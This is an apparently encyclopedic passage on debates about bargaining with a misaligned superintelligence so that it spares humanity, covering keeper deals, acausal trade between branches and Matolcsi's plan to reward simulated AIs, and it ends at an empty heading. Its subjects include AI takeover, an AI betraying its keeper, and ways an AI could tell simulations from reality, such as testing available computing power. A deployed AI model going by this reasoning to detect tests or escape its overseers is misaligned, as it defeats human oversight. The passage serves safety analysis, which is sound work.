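A keeper who could read the AI's intentions would still have to decide how large a share to demand. If the keeper would release the AI for any share, the AI has no reason to promise more than the smallest one. The keeper would have to see what fraction the AI really intended to give up, and refuse to release it if that was too little.

Refusing is risky if other laboratories are close behind, because the next unfriendly AI can offer the first a better deal than the keeper does. In one reader's example, the first AI wants paperclips and the next one, at another laboratory, wants staples. If the first accepts the keeper's terms, half the universe becomes paperclips and there are hardly any staples. If it turns the keeper down, the second AI, once somebody releases it, makes three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. Both AIs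 do better and people get nothing. This deal also requires that the first AI be able to predict that the second will make the paperclips, which Soares thinks is more plausible if the two have similar designs.

The keeper must also say what they want. Soares imagines people who want only diamonds and describe a diamond as four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. This description leaves a great deal open for a mind that doesn't plan in English, and what people really want is much harder to describe than a diamond. Giving the AI examples labelled "good" and "bad" doesn't solve this, because some of the things labelled good only looked good to the people labelling them, and the AI could honour the bargain by producing more of those.

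Some readers objected that a superintelligence would know what people meant, perhaps better than they did themselves, or could promise to find out. It probably would understand, but it would owe people only what it had committed to. The keeper would still have to check that the commitment referred to what people meant and not to something close to it.

### Devils and angels

A keeper who could do all this could predict the AI's decisions far into the future and find the idea of a good outcome among its concepts. Soares writes that "those who can deal with devils, don't need to," because he thinks someone with those abilities could build a friendly AI instead.

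He also describes a scheme that needs no trust. The keeper leaves the AI stored on a disk unless it writes code, in a form the keeper can check, for a new AI that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want on reflection. If it refuses, the keeper tries another AI. The reader with the staples example doubted that people could get an AI to accept so little, because all the AIs that people might build could agree to refuse anything less than half and divide that half among their goals according to how likely each AI was to exist. An AI with a probability *p* of being the one on the disk would expect 0.001*p* of the universe by accepting the keeper's offer, and 0.5*p* under the joint policy if people gave in.

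The slogan overstates the link between checking a bargain and building a friendly AI. Checking a design may be much easier than inventing one, as another reader noted, and Soares allows that building a friendly AI would take significantly more work. So people could be able to check a bargain without being able to build a friendly AI. In that case, though, the scheme with the disk would serve them better than the original deal, because they would get a design they could check before letting anything out.

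Another proposal tries to avoid the dependence requirement by finding an AI of roughly human ability that is honourable enough to keep its promises even in extreme situations. People would offer it resources in return for help, and it would keep its side of the deal even if it knew that they could not have detected a betrayal. People would still have to distinguish it from an AI that only seemed honourable.

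### Paying the AI out of its own concession

Perhaps people could improve the offer with simulations like Nelson's, using resources from their half of the universe. They would promise to run many copies of the AI and give paperclips to the copies that treated people well.

Soares objects that the AI's reward would come out of the resources it gave up. If the AI takes everything, people never run the copies of it, so it was certainly the original, and it gets 1 universe of paperclips. If it hands over half and people then reward it with 1% of the universe, it ends up with 0.51. Taking everything gets it more paperclips, so it does that.

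A larger reward doesn't help, because if people give back a share *r* from their half, the AI gets 0.5 + *r*, which reaches its maximum of 1 only if they return everything. More copies don't help either, because the AI counts paperclips, not copies of itself. In Nelson's plan, the reward came from a different future, so the unfriendly AI's choice didn't reduce the resources people could offer. Soares's calculation doesn't apply to rewards of that kind, which he discussed separately with readers of the essay. Matolcsi thinks the essay refutes several weaker simulation arguments but never addresses the strongest one.

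The number of copies would matter to an AI that cared only about its own sensory observations. People could run so many copies that the AI would almost certainly be one, and they could give a low reward to any copy that betrayed them. Soares replies that getting an AI to care only about its observations is itself an alignment problem. He also considers the low rewards a threat, which he expects an agent that follows logical decision theory to ignore.

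Another suggestion is to train the AI in a series of increasingly complex simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. Soares thinks the AI would recognize the real world, because it would be the first one that contained a convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it would have vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run. The AI could test how much computing power was available by setting itself problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A reader gave the example of an AI that builds a planet-sized computer and uses it to factor a very large number. If the computer is simulated, the people running the simulation must factor the number themselves or let the computer fail. They would therefore need more computing power than the AI they were trying to fool.

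### One part in 10²⁴

People could ask for much less than half. Soares estimates that one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. Let ε be the chance that the keeper would have noticed a planned betrayal and refused to release the AI. Then *b* = (1 − ε)*a*, and the earlier condition becomes ε > *f*. The AI should give up half the universe only if the keeper had a more than 50% chance of catching it, but it should give up a star system if that chance was above 10⁻²⁴.

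Soares thinks a superintelligence could be certain enough to rule that out, absurd as this seems. Getting down to a probability of 10⁻²⁴ takes about 80 fair coin tosses' worth of evidence (Soares says roughly 75), since each toss halves the probability. The AI could get this evidence by studying human brains in great detail, and by looking back at how its keeper inspected it and noticing that they never examined the part that would have given it away.

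Soares accepts that people are at least slightly more likely to release a friendly AI than an unfriendly one, but says this is the wrong comparison. In his view, the AI has a reason to keep its side of the bargain only if the keeper's decision about that particular AI depended on what it was going to do. The keeper's skill at rejecting other AIs doesn't give it that reason.

The calculation works only if the coin tosses are independent. If the AI interprets all its evidence with one theory of how people think, and that theory has a one in a billion chance of being badly wrong, more evidence of the same kind won't reduce its doubt to 10⁻²⁴. But the remaining doubt helps people only if it favours them. Perhaps an AI that planned to betray the keeper would have been more persuasive, in which case *b* is larger than *a* and the AI has even less reason to keep the bargain. One reader thought an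 AI might see faint correlations between its own decisions and almost everything else, including the keeper's choice, and compared their effect to shuffling a deck that is already random.

Soares also supposes that the AI is willing to use something like a star's worth of resources to study people. An AI that did so only to avoid giving up a star would save nothing. It would have to find a method that used fewer resources or want the results for some other purpose.

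Soares is a little less pessimistic about an AI with diminishing returns. If it mainly wants to protect its own reward signal, for example, the last star system may add almost nothing to its security, so it might give up that system for a remote chance of benefiting from sparing people. He agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He writes that if his numbers are wrong somewhere, people might get a few kilograms of computing hardware to live in.

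### Half the universe or a billionth of it

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Soares attacks the wrong claim in most of the essay. He agreed that people won't get a large share of the universe through decision theory, but he thought the important claim was that a misaligned AI is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. In his view, Soares switches to discussing half the universe partway through, and almost concedes the point when he returns to small shares at the end.

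Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on why people let the AI out. The AI might spare them because it cares slightly about them, or because someone else gives it something in return. Soares had similarly thought that the AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. But he refused to call this a trade between people and the AI, because people would have lost almost everything in their part of the universe and would be relying on aliens to be competent and compassionate.

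In autumn 2025 Greenblatt quantified his view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thought keeping people alive would set the AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. He estimated the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control, or perhaps a trillionth if it kept people only as digital copies. He thought there was about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance of a sufficient motive.

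A billionth is a million billion times Soares's star system. If the AI had to weigh giving up that share against the chance that its keeper would have caught it, it would need about 30 coin tosses' worth of evidence to refuse, instead of 80. On Greenblatt's figures, a bargain over the AI's release is therefore less promising than a request for one star, and the case for survival has to rest on the other motives.

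Soares and Yudkowsky dispute the first of these, slight concern for people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website, argues that an AI could have some good values without having all of humanity's values at a low weight. It would have to care about people in precisely the right way. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected on different grounds, pointing out that a billionth of the universe may be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with people in it, other things being equal, and still prefer the galaxy to keeping them.

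Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, in which the AI would spend a small fraction of its wealth on people however rich it turned out to be. Humans often have preferences like this. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics thought this was peculiar to human minds and saw little reason to expect it in an AI. Decision theory cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what preferences the AI would have.

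They also disagreed about outside buyers. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for its own reasons at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at about 75%. The second figure assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody pays more for a different outcome. If each of those conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, the figure would fall to about 19%. One commenter thought that buyers might prefer an untouched frozen copy of humanity, or a pleasant zoo, to people living as they chose. The commenter also thought that scanned copies would appeal to more buyers, since the AI could rebuild the solar system later for anyone who wanted it. Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something nearly as bad for people as death. Without doubts about their own reasoning, the commenter would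 have put the chance of trade saving people below 1%.

Even an AI that gains a lot from trade might kill people to win. Greenblatt says that a very small motive to spare people would prevent few deaths during the takeover, when killing could improve the AI's chances. Overall, he estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about 25% of the time. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, answers that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, though not certain.

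In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin estimates an expected death toll of about 89% if an AI takes over. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as these arguments assume. When current systems defy people, he writes, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona, and an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

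## Trade between worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails

Soares objected that people would be rewarding the captive AI with resources the AI had just given up. This objection doesn't apply if the reward comes from a world where people never lost control. Suppose that in some branches people build a friendly AI, and in others a paperclip maximizer takes over. The friendly AI makes some paperclips in its branches, and in exchange the paperclip maximizer spares Earth in the others.

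A LessWrong post that credits the idea to Greenblatt describes the trade from the unfriendly AI's side. The AI, called Clippy, is about to take control and has reliable evidence that its training is over. It considers who else, including humanity, might have come to control Earth's future, how likely each was to win, and what each would want. Clippy notices that people care a great deal about avoiding human deaths, even compared with creating new lives, so it preserves Earth and a small share of the universe for them. In return, it expects people to give it something they will hardly miss in the worlds they win, such as some distant superclusters of galaxies.

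In the post, Clippy starts considering the bargain because it worries that victorious humans may be simulating it. Commenters pointed out that the bargain doesn't depend on this worry, because an AI certain it is in base reality can still want paperclips in other branches. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, those branches exist whether or not anyone simulates them.

In the worlds where people manage to build a friendly AI, that AI would make the deal for them, predicting the unfriendly AI and handing over some galaxies. People alive today can't make the deal themselves, because they can't predict a superintelligence, as Soares stressed, and they have no galaxies to give away.

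### What the AI would charge

Let *f* be the weight of the worlds where alignment succeeds and *u* the weight of the worlds where this particular AI wins. Let *P* be the payment it gets in each world of the first kind, and *c* what it loses by sparing Earth in each world of the second. Suppose the friendly AI pays if it predicts that the other AI would spare Earth, and otherwise doesn't. A policy of sparing Earth then costs the unfriendly AI *u* × *c* and brings it *f* × *P*. If it values paperclips linearly, it accepts only if

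*f* × *P* > *u* × *c*.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that worlds where alignment succeeds give the AI ten planets in exchange for sparing one. Suppose alignment succeeds with weight 0.2, this AI wins with weight 0.5, and other AIs win the rest. By sparing Earth, the AI gives up 0.5 planets on average and gains 2, so it accepts. It would accept any offer above 2.5 planets.

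Now let *f* be one in a trillion and leave *u* at 0.5. Ten planets are far too few, and the smallest acceptable offer is 500 billion. Soares estimates that the reachable universe contains about 10²⁴ star systems. If each has at least one planet, 500 billion planets are less than a trillionth of the total. A friendly AI could therefore still offer enough planets even if its own existence had been very unlikely.

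People have to gain as well. Let *v* be the largest number of planets they would give up in a world they win to save Earth in a losing world of equal weight. They gain if *u* × *v* is greater than *f* × *P*. Putting the two conditions together gives

*u* × *c* < *f* × *P* < *u* × *v*,

and some price satisfies both sides whenever *v* is greater than *c*. The weights don't affect whether a mutually acceptable price exists. They affect how high it is, and a friendly AI can't pay more than it owns.

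If both sides have linear returns and people want only as much flourishing as possible, *v* is no greater than *c* and there is nothing to trade. Soares made this point to a reader who had asked about neighbouring branches. He argued that the survivors have no reason to fill half a universe with paperclips in exchange for half a universe of fun elsewhere, since they could use their own half for fun. He suspected that the survivors' returns might even be increasing, because two people in one room can have more fun than two people in separate rooms.

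A reader found this "astronomically wrong", arguing that two people in one room may be better than two people apart, but two rooms of a trillion people each are almost as good as one room of two trillion. This reader would take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, loved ones included, over a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Someone else objected that the reader had confused enjoying other people's company with thinking it good that they exist. The reader answered that even an impartial person could value each additional life less than the last. For anyone who does, *v* is well above *c*, because Earth is all that people would have in a world they lost, while ten planets are a tiny share of what they would have in a world they won. Matolcsi grants that the deal is a bad one for a total utilitarian, who counts every life equally wherever it is. He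 would still accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children killed.

An AI with diminishing returns would accept less in exchange. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root. In a world it controls, it loses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ units of value by giving up one star system out of 10²⁴. In a world it has lost, its first star system is worth 1 unit. It would give up a star system in the first world for one in the second as long as *f* was more than about 5 × 10⁻¹³ times *u*. An AI with linear returns would make the same trade only if *f* exceeded *u*. Diminishing returns on the human side are enough to make trade possible, so it doesn't depend on the AI having them too, as one commenter thought it might.

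The arrangement moves resources between worlds but doesn't create any. As another commenter put it, such trade can multiply whatever success people have at alignment but can't replace it. If *f* is zero, no offer can be large enough.

### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares's main objection is that *f* may be effectively zero. If people are 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory, he wrote, the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers with everything they had. Each coincidence halves the weight of the surviving branches, so with *n* of them *f* is 2⁻ⁿ and the friendly AI must give up about 2ⁿ × *c*. The table shows that amount as a share of everything the friendly AI owns. The middle column assumes that the unfriendly AI gives up one star system to spare people, and the last column assumes that it gives up a billionth of the universe, the upper end of Greenblatt's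 estimate.

| Coincidences | Price if *c* is one star system | Price if *c* is a billionth of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% |
| 30 | 10⁻¹⁵ | more than everything |
| 50 | 10⁻⁹ | more than everything |
| 75 | 4% | more than everything |
| 80 | more than everything | more than everything |

Soares doesn't think the odds of success are as bad as 2⁻⁷⁵, and his objection doesn't require them to be. A person can be 20% confident that alignment will succeed without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. Someone who doesn't know which may put the chance of heads at 50%, but the coin will land the same way in practically every branch. Alignment may be similar. The underlying computer science may be forgiving enough for civilization to bumble through in nearly every branch starting from today, or civilization may be so far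 from up to the task that nearly every branch fails. Soares guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other and that people don't know which.

An unfriendly AI that has taken over can better judge whether people could have succeeded at alignment, because it has seen them fail and understands the computer science far better than they did. If it concludes that they were always going to fail, it has no reason to care about their earlier estimate of 20%, unless it follows a decision theory that requires it to reason as if it knew only what they knew.

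Matolcsi asked why we should count only branches that split from ours after today. The survivors need only belong to a civilization similar enough to ours to come up with the same idea, and that civilization could have branched off 200 years ago. Soares replied that with an earlier starting point, more branches survive, but the survivors have more failed worlds to look after and less reason to care about any one of them. People who split off at the last minute would care especially about us, but practically all of them would be dead too.

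The ratio of failures to successes is what matters, so the larger number of failed worlds isn't a problem in itself. If one in a million branches since 1824 succeeds, each survivor has to compensate about a million failed worlds, and at one star system each this takes 10⁻¹⁸ of its universe. The second drawback is harder to dismiss, because it changes who does the saving. Soares compared people who take credit for such a rescue to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi thought the comparison fair if the rescuers were a distant and much wiser branch of humanity, but unfair if they were genetic copies of people now alive, whose willingness to make the trade is correlated with ours.

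The two sides then argued about how far back one has to go. Soares explained that he had meant 75 coincidences as the point at which a trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate. He agreed that fifty years would very likely be enough, because small quantum events can change who is born. Over a few years, he expected 75 coincidences to be too few, though he had not thought about it in detail. Matolcsi thought the world was more chaotic than that. He suggested that someone might attack Taiwan with nuclear weapons and halt chip production, or that the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments.

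Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's view was at odds with his career. Suppose his work lowers the risk of a takeover by only one in 10 billion. A single quantum event around the time of his conception could have prevented his birth, so one such event can change the odds by at least that much, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even an extra week of his work, gained because the weather spared him an illness, should lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion. If nothing people do can shift the odds by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, they would do better to buy malaria bednets than to work on AI risk.

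Greenblatt noticed a weakness in this argument: one in 10 billion is an average over everything that might be true about alignment, including the possibility that it is a close call, so success could have less weight if alignment is in fact hopeless. Soares similarly replied that the worlds where his choices matter give him a reason to work, but he may not be living in one. He can therefore consistently work on AI safety and expect the doomed worlds to be beyond rescue. But the argument makes it difficult to be confident that *every* world where people lose is 75 coincidences from safety. Matolcsi thought that if the true weight of success were one in a billion, Soares's work would still be worthwhile, but offering an AI enough to accept a year's delay would become difficult.

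### Which AI to pay

Soares's second objection is that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to trade with. He wrote that perhaps 1% of branches survive, 1% make paperclips, 1% make giant gold obelisks, and so on through a very long list, rather than 99% making paperclips. The survivors would have a hard time working out what the AI that killed their counterparts wanted, because they would never have met it.

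Suppose there are *K* possible goals, all equally likely, and let *U* be the total weight of the worlds where some unfriendly AI wins. Each goal then wins with weight *U*/*K*. The survivors can't pay all of them in full, so in each branch they pick one goal at random, perhaps with a quantum device, and pay only that one. An AI with a given goal therefore gets *P* in worlds with a total weight of *f*/*K*. It accepts if

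(*f*/*K*) × *P* > (*U*/*K*) × *c*,

and *K* cancels, just as the number of possible AIs did in the 2010 reply about sampling. If *f* is 0.2, *U* is 0.8 and there are a million goals, the obelisk-maker wins with weight 8 in 10 million and gets paid with weight 2 in 10 million. It still accepts any price above four planets for one. An AI with diminishing returns might prefer a small payment in every surviving branch to a large one in a few, and a commenter suggested that the survivors could work out an average of the possible goals and pay for that.

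The cancellation requires the survivors to pick each goal about as often as it actually wins. If they pick obelisks a thousand times too rarely, the obelisk-maker will require 4,000 planets instead of four. The AI must also expect them to sample well, because it can't check. One LessWrong commenter proposed that people start keeping durable records of AI development now, including the plans and relative power of those involved, so that any future victor can estimate who else might have won.

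Soares later strengthened the objection. The survivors would have to sample from the civilizations that really died, but they could sample only from those that *plausibly* died, and he thought there might be enormously more of these. He compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. Long afterwards, it is far easier to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles than to pick out only the arrangements that would return to the corner if run backwards. Each bit of leftover uncertainty halves the share of the traded resources that goes to real AIs. With 50 bits left over, and survivors in one branch in a billion, the survivors would have to give about 10²⁴ star systems, or the whole universe, in exchange for one. Soares thought 1,000 bits quite possible.

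Matolcsi replied that the AI can't work out from first principles which worlds are real any better than the survivors can, so it shouldn't be confident that its own world is real. After a long exchange, he offered Soares a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right. Soares conceded while they were settling the terms. He agreed that the survivors didn't need to imagine dead civilizations, because they could wait for an alien species in their own part of space to build an unfriendly AI and use that as their sample. He called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect".

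The concession applies only to an AI that can't tell whether it has really won or is being tested by someone more powerful, so it again relies on the possibility of simulation. Soares also still thought the scheme amounted to the AI selling people, or scans of them, to nearby aliens. Some of those aliens might be honouring a bargain, but he expected many to have their own reasons for buying.

### Can a world that hardly exists be a partner?

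If alignment was almost certain to fail from the start, the worlds containing a friendly AI to trade with have almost no weight. Whether an unfriendly AI should still trade with that friendly AI depends on how the unfriendly AI treats facts it has already learned.

The usual test case is counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks you for $100. He truthfully explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, provided he had predicted that you would pay on tails. You already know you have lost the toss, but beforehand a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. In a harder version, the stranger uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, so the agent has to pay for the sake of an outcome that was never possible in any branch.

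The difficulty of alignment is more like the digit than the coin. An AI that counts only branches that exist uses an *f* of 2⁻⁷⁵ and wants nearly 4 × 10²² planets for each one it gives up, while an AI that judges its policy from the position of someone who was 20% confident of success uses 0.2 and wants four. This choice affects the exchange rate more than anything else in the dispute.

Soares thinks that agents can sensibly ignore what they know about a late digit of pi but should be suspicious of offers that depend on their ignoring how competent their own civilization is. He likens an invitation to insure all civilizations regardless of competence to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. A competent civilization would see that most of the other participants were doomed and that it would be giving up resources to save them. One reader replied that friendly AIs would be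 making these deals, and that they can set aside how competent their makers were without damaging their ability to reason. This reader put the chance of humanity surviving to a substantial extent through some such insurance at about 30%, if nothing requiring fewer resources saved it first.

Others rejected the updateless approach itself. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act as though imaginary ones mattered. Someone asked why a person with that view would ever want to bind their later self, who knows more. The commenter answered that the later self has different incentives, like Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached the cash machine. A paperclip maximizer could take the same view, since a world that could not have existed contains no paperclips.

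### Better uses for the money

A friendly AI willing to insure failed worlds would still have other uses for its resources. Soares expects competent civilizations to buy such insurance, but for their own rare failures. If a civilization succeeds in 99.9% of its branches and a group of rogues launches an unfriendly AI in the remaining 0.1%, the condition implies that saving a planet in the failed branches takes about a thousandth of a planet from the successful ones. The civilization also knows roughly what those rogues would build, so it can trade with the right AI. Insuring a species like ours would take more resources and be less certain to work.

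Greenblatt thought the insurance could work among civilizations that look about as competent as ours. Soares seemed to put the chance of an AI takeover at around 85%. Greenblatt argued that even if our world fails and alignment is in the hardest tenth of the possibilities, more than 0.1% of those civilizations should still keep control. In Soares's summary of the argument, each failed world still gets a trillionth of a universe if each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on the pool, one civilization in a thousand survives, and the AIs demand a thousand times as much to cover distance and transaction costs. But he worried that failures would be so strongly correlated that hardly any members of the pool would survive to contribute. Greenblatt thought kindness was more likely than insurance to result in human survival.

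Other unfriendly AIs would also make offers. One that controls a different doomed branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turns its last planet into staples. The survivors would have to offer more. They probably could for a planet with people on it, since an AI with linear returns won't offer more than the staples are worth to it.

The survivors might also use fewer resources if they skipped the trade with the unfriendly AI and recreated the lost people in their own universe. A commenter who leaned towards this thought it would be much easier than trading for a planet in another universe, and wasn't sure that preventing extinction in other universes was worth any resources. Whether recreation is an adequate substitute depends on what people want to save. A copy is enough if they care that someone with their memories goes on living, but if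 they want the original bodies to survive, only the AI that has power over them can help.

### Would the survivors pay?

By the time a friendly AI could hand over any planets, the people it serves would already be safe. Matolcsi worried that he would then be less willing to keep his side of the trade. While he feared that an AI would kill everyone he loved, giving up a few planets to prevent it seemed an obvious bargain. A million years after things had turned out well, he might see only ten good planets being given to a stranger to make paperclips. He wanted to commit himself in advance because he suspected that if he only promised to think it over, his future self would excuse himself by deciding he was a total utilitarian.

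A reader doubted that a commitment of this kind means anything, comparing it to a child's vow to spend any fortune he ever makes on comic books and action figures, which the adult he becomes will ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep the promise if it took only one part in a hundred million of his money. The reader objected that extra money matters less to us as we get richer, but extra planets might not matter less to future utilitarians, who could put every one to good use. Another commenter warned against making any firm commitments, because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands.

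The AI doesn't need to be certain that the survivors will keep their side of the trade. If it thinks they will with probability *r*, its condition becomes *r* × *f* × *P* > *u* × *c*. One commenter expected that an AI with no idea whether they would do so would set *r* at 0.5, which only doubles what the survivors must offer. But *r* could be lower. A commenter on the post about Clippy thought that any superintelligence with some knowledge of human nature would predict that people would destroy a defeated AI and forget about its paperclips.

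But the survivors don't all have to agree. Soares seemed to expect that people would come to share one set of values after long reflection, and that those values might favour other uses for the planets. Matolcsi hoped for a future in which people still had different values and could act on them. He calculated that if everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, about 80 people could together contribute a hundred-millionth of it.

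## David Matolcsi's proposal to reward simulated AIs (2024)

Trade between branches requires the survivors to do something specific for an AI they have never met. Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, published on 29 September 2024, gives the most detailed plan for this. The plan resembles Nelson's 2007 scheme, but the survivors reward the AI with real planets, and the AI must commit itself before it is smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

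### The rules

Matolcsi proposes that if people build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe, they should use a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the people running the simulation watch what it does. To earn a reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. It must also leave them free to live on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out.

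The AI must do all this before it becomes much smarter or better informed, because a mature superintelligence might recognize a simulation. It breaks the rules if it first builds far more intelligent successors, starts colonizing space on a large scale, or runs computations meant to strain the simulators' hardware. It may take as long as it needs to rewrite itself. This could be hard, because making such a commitment reliably means solving much of the alignment problem. Afterwards it can conquer the rest of the universe. As it explores, it will probably become more confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer change its mind about people. This rule is meant to prevent the AI from reconsidering its bargain after it has spread across the universe, as Soares's captive AI did.

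If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it can use however it likes except to torture anyone. If it fails, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi also says what he would offer for other outcomes.

| What the AI does | Planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alive and free | 10 |
| Also improves Earth in ways people then and now would accept | 20 |
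| Kills some people while taking over | fewer than 10, in proportion to the deaths |
| Leaves only some human population alive in freedom | 2 |
| Kills everyone but runs conscious digital copies of them | 2 |

An AI in base reality has to guess that its possible simulators want something similar. Matolcsi thinks this resembles the prediction problems the AI solved in training, when it learned which answers people would reward, but is harder because the AI has never dealt with the simulators. His request, "leave these people alone", is also simpler than that of Soares's keeper, "fill half the universe with whatever we value", because it needs much less interpretation.

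### Why rewards and not punishments

Matolcsi thinks it is wrong to influence an agent by damaging what it cares about, and he suspects that a clever AI would ignore threats anyway. A paperclip maximizer that refuses his offer is no worse off than if nobody had thought of the plan, so the offer is not a threat in the sense used so far. The maximizer still keeps everything in the worlds it wins, and it loses nothing in the worlds that people win.

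Soares objected that the plan does threaten an AI that cares about its own experiences, counted across all its instances, because those experiences would be better if nobody had made the offer. Whether they would be better depends on how the AI combines them. Suppose the original values its life at 100, and 99 simulated copies that refuse the deal each value life on a server at 1. The copies reduce the average from 100 to 1.99, so an AI that cares about the average has good reason to call the plan a threat. But they raise the total from 100 to 199, so an AI that cares about the total is better off for having been simulated.

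Matolcsi wanted a better bargain from an AI that cares only about surviving or finishing a limited task. The AI would build a successor that is aligned with humanity but will protect the AI, then hand over power to it. A simulated AI that did this would certainly survive, while one that merely spared people would have a 50% chance and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance. Let *s* be the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, and suppose that in reality the successor would fail to protect it 1% of the time. Handing over power is then better for the AI than merely sparing people if 0.5*s* > 0.01(1 − *s*), which means *s* is above about 2%.

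However, anyone else who can run simulations could make the same AI a similar offer, and Greenblatt expected this competition to force people to offer so much that they gained little. The AI could also conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy succeed, much like the AI in Nelson's withdrawn draft. Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail, but he kept it in case it worked on some AI.

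### How many simulations?

If a paperclip maximizer assigns probability *s* to being in one of these simulations, then by sparing people it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is simulated. It should spare them if 10*s* > 1 − *s*, which requires *s* to be above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi expects *s* to be much higher, because a successful civilization could run many simulations of a moment that happens only once in each real history. Soares accepted that some copies of us are in simulations but saw no particular reason why the simulators would reward an AI for being nice to people. Matolcsi replied that humanity's descendants have at least as much reason to simulate this period as an unaligned AI does.

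It may look as though people could get the AI to comply just by running enough simulations. But suppose the AI has linear returns and chooses one policy for all its instances. Let *N* be the number of simulations in each world that people win, and *g* the payment in each. As before, *f* is the weight of those worlds, *u* the weight of the worlds this AI wins, and *c* what it loses by sparing people in one of them. It accepts if

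*f* × *N* × *g* > *u* × *c*.

This is the condition for trade between branches, with *N* × *g* as the payment *P*. A million simulations that each give the AI ten planets are worth as much to it as a single payment of 10 million planets. An AI that considers only which instance it is reaches the same condition. If it counts instances by weight, the odds that it is in a simulation are *f* × *N* to *u*, and it complies if those odds times *g* exceed *c*.

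Soares concluded that the argument didn't need the simulations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the post would have been better if it had stopped after explaining the trade. Matolcsi granted that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal agent, but he thought his critics were too confident that the first AI to take over would be an ideal agent. It might follow causal decision theory, or dismiss small chances as people often do.

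Suppose *f* is 0.001 and *u* is 0.999. If people run one simulation and give the AI in it 10 million planets, the AI has a 0.1% chance of being in that simulation. If they run a million simulations and give ten planets in each, the chance is 99.9%. The expected total that people give is 10,000 planets either way, but an AI that ignores one-in-a-thousand chances will respond only to the second arrangement. Matolcsi expects running the simulations to take few resources compared with the rewards, so dividing the reward among many simulations adds almost nothing to the total resources needed. He also thinks people might have to run simulations anyway to find out what the AIs they were trading with would do.

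Habryka and Greenblatt argued that relying on an imperfect reasoner is dangerous, because if simulations can influence an AI in this way, others can use them to take everything it has. Another commenter thought that someone would exploit such a gullible AI before it took over the world. Matolcsi answered that human descendants would probably be the first simulators the AI thought of. It might make terrible bargains with others later, but by then it would have bound itself not to harm people.

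The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an unaligned AI could run simulations too. If people have a 1% chance of winning and the AI has a 99% chance, and whichever side wins runs a million simulations, then people run only about 1% of the simulations that a young AI might be in. Bushnaq suggested that the AI could use this to keep its younger self confident that it was free to do as it liked, and that people could not get more than their chance of winning warranted, however many simulations they ran.

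Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to run the simulations and also offer a larger reward than people do. His reply works for an AI with linear returns. The AI's simulations don't change the odds between being in base reality and being in a human simulation, so they give the young AI a reason to kill people only if they reward it for doing so. In this example, the human simulations offer an expected 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 100,000 planets. To match that, the AI would have to give away about 100,000 planets in each world it won, to avoid giving up one. But if the young AI ignores anything with a probability of 1%, Bushnaq's strategy succeeds without any reward, so the AIs for which the number of simulations matters are also the ones that counter-simulations could sway.

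### The cost of delay

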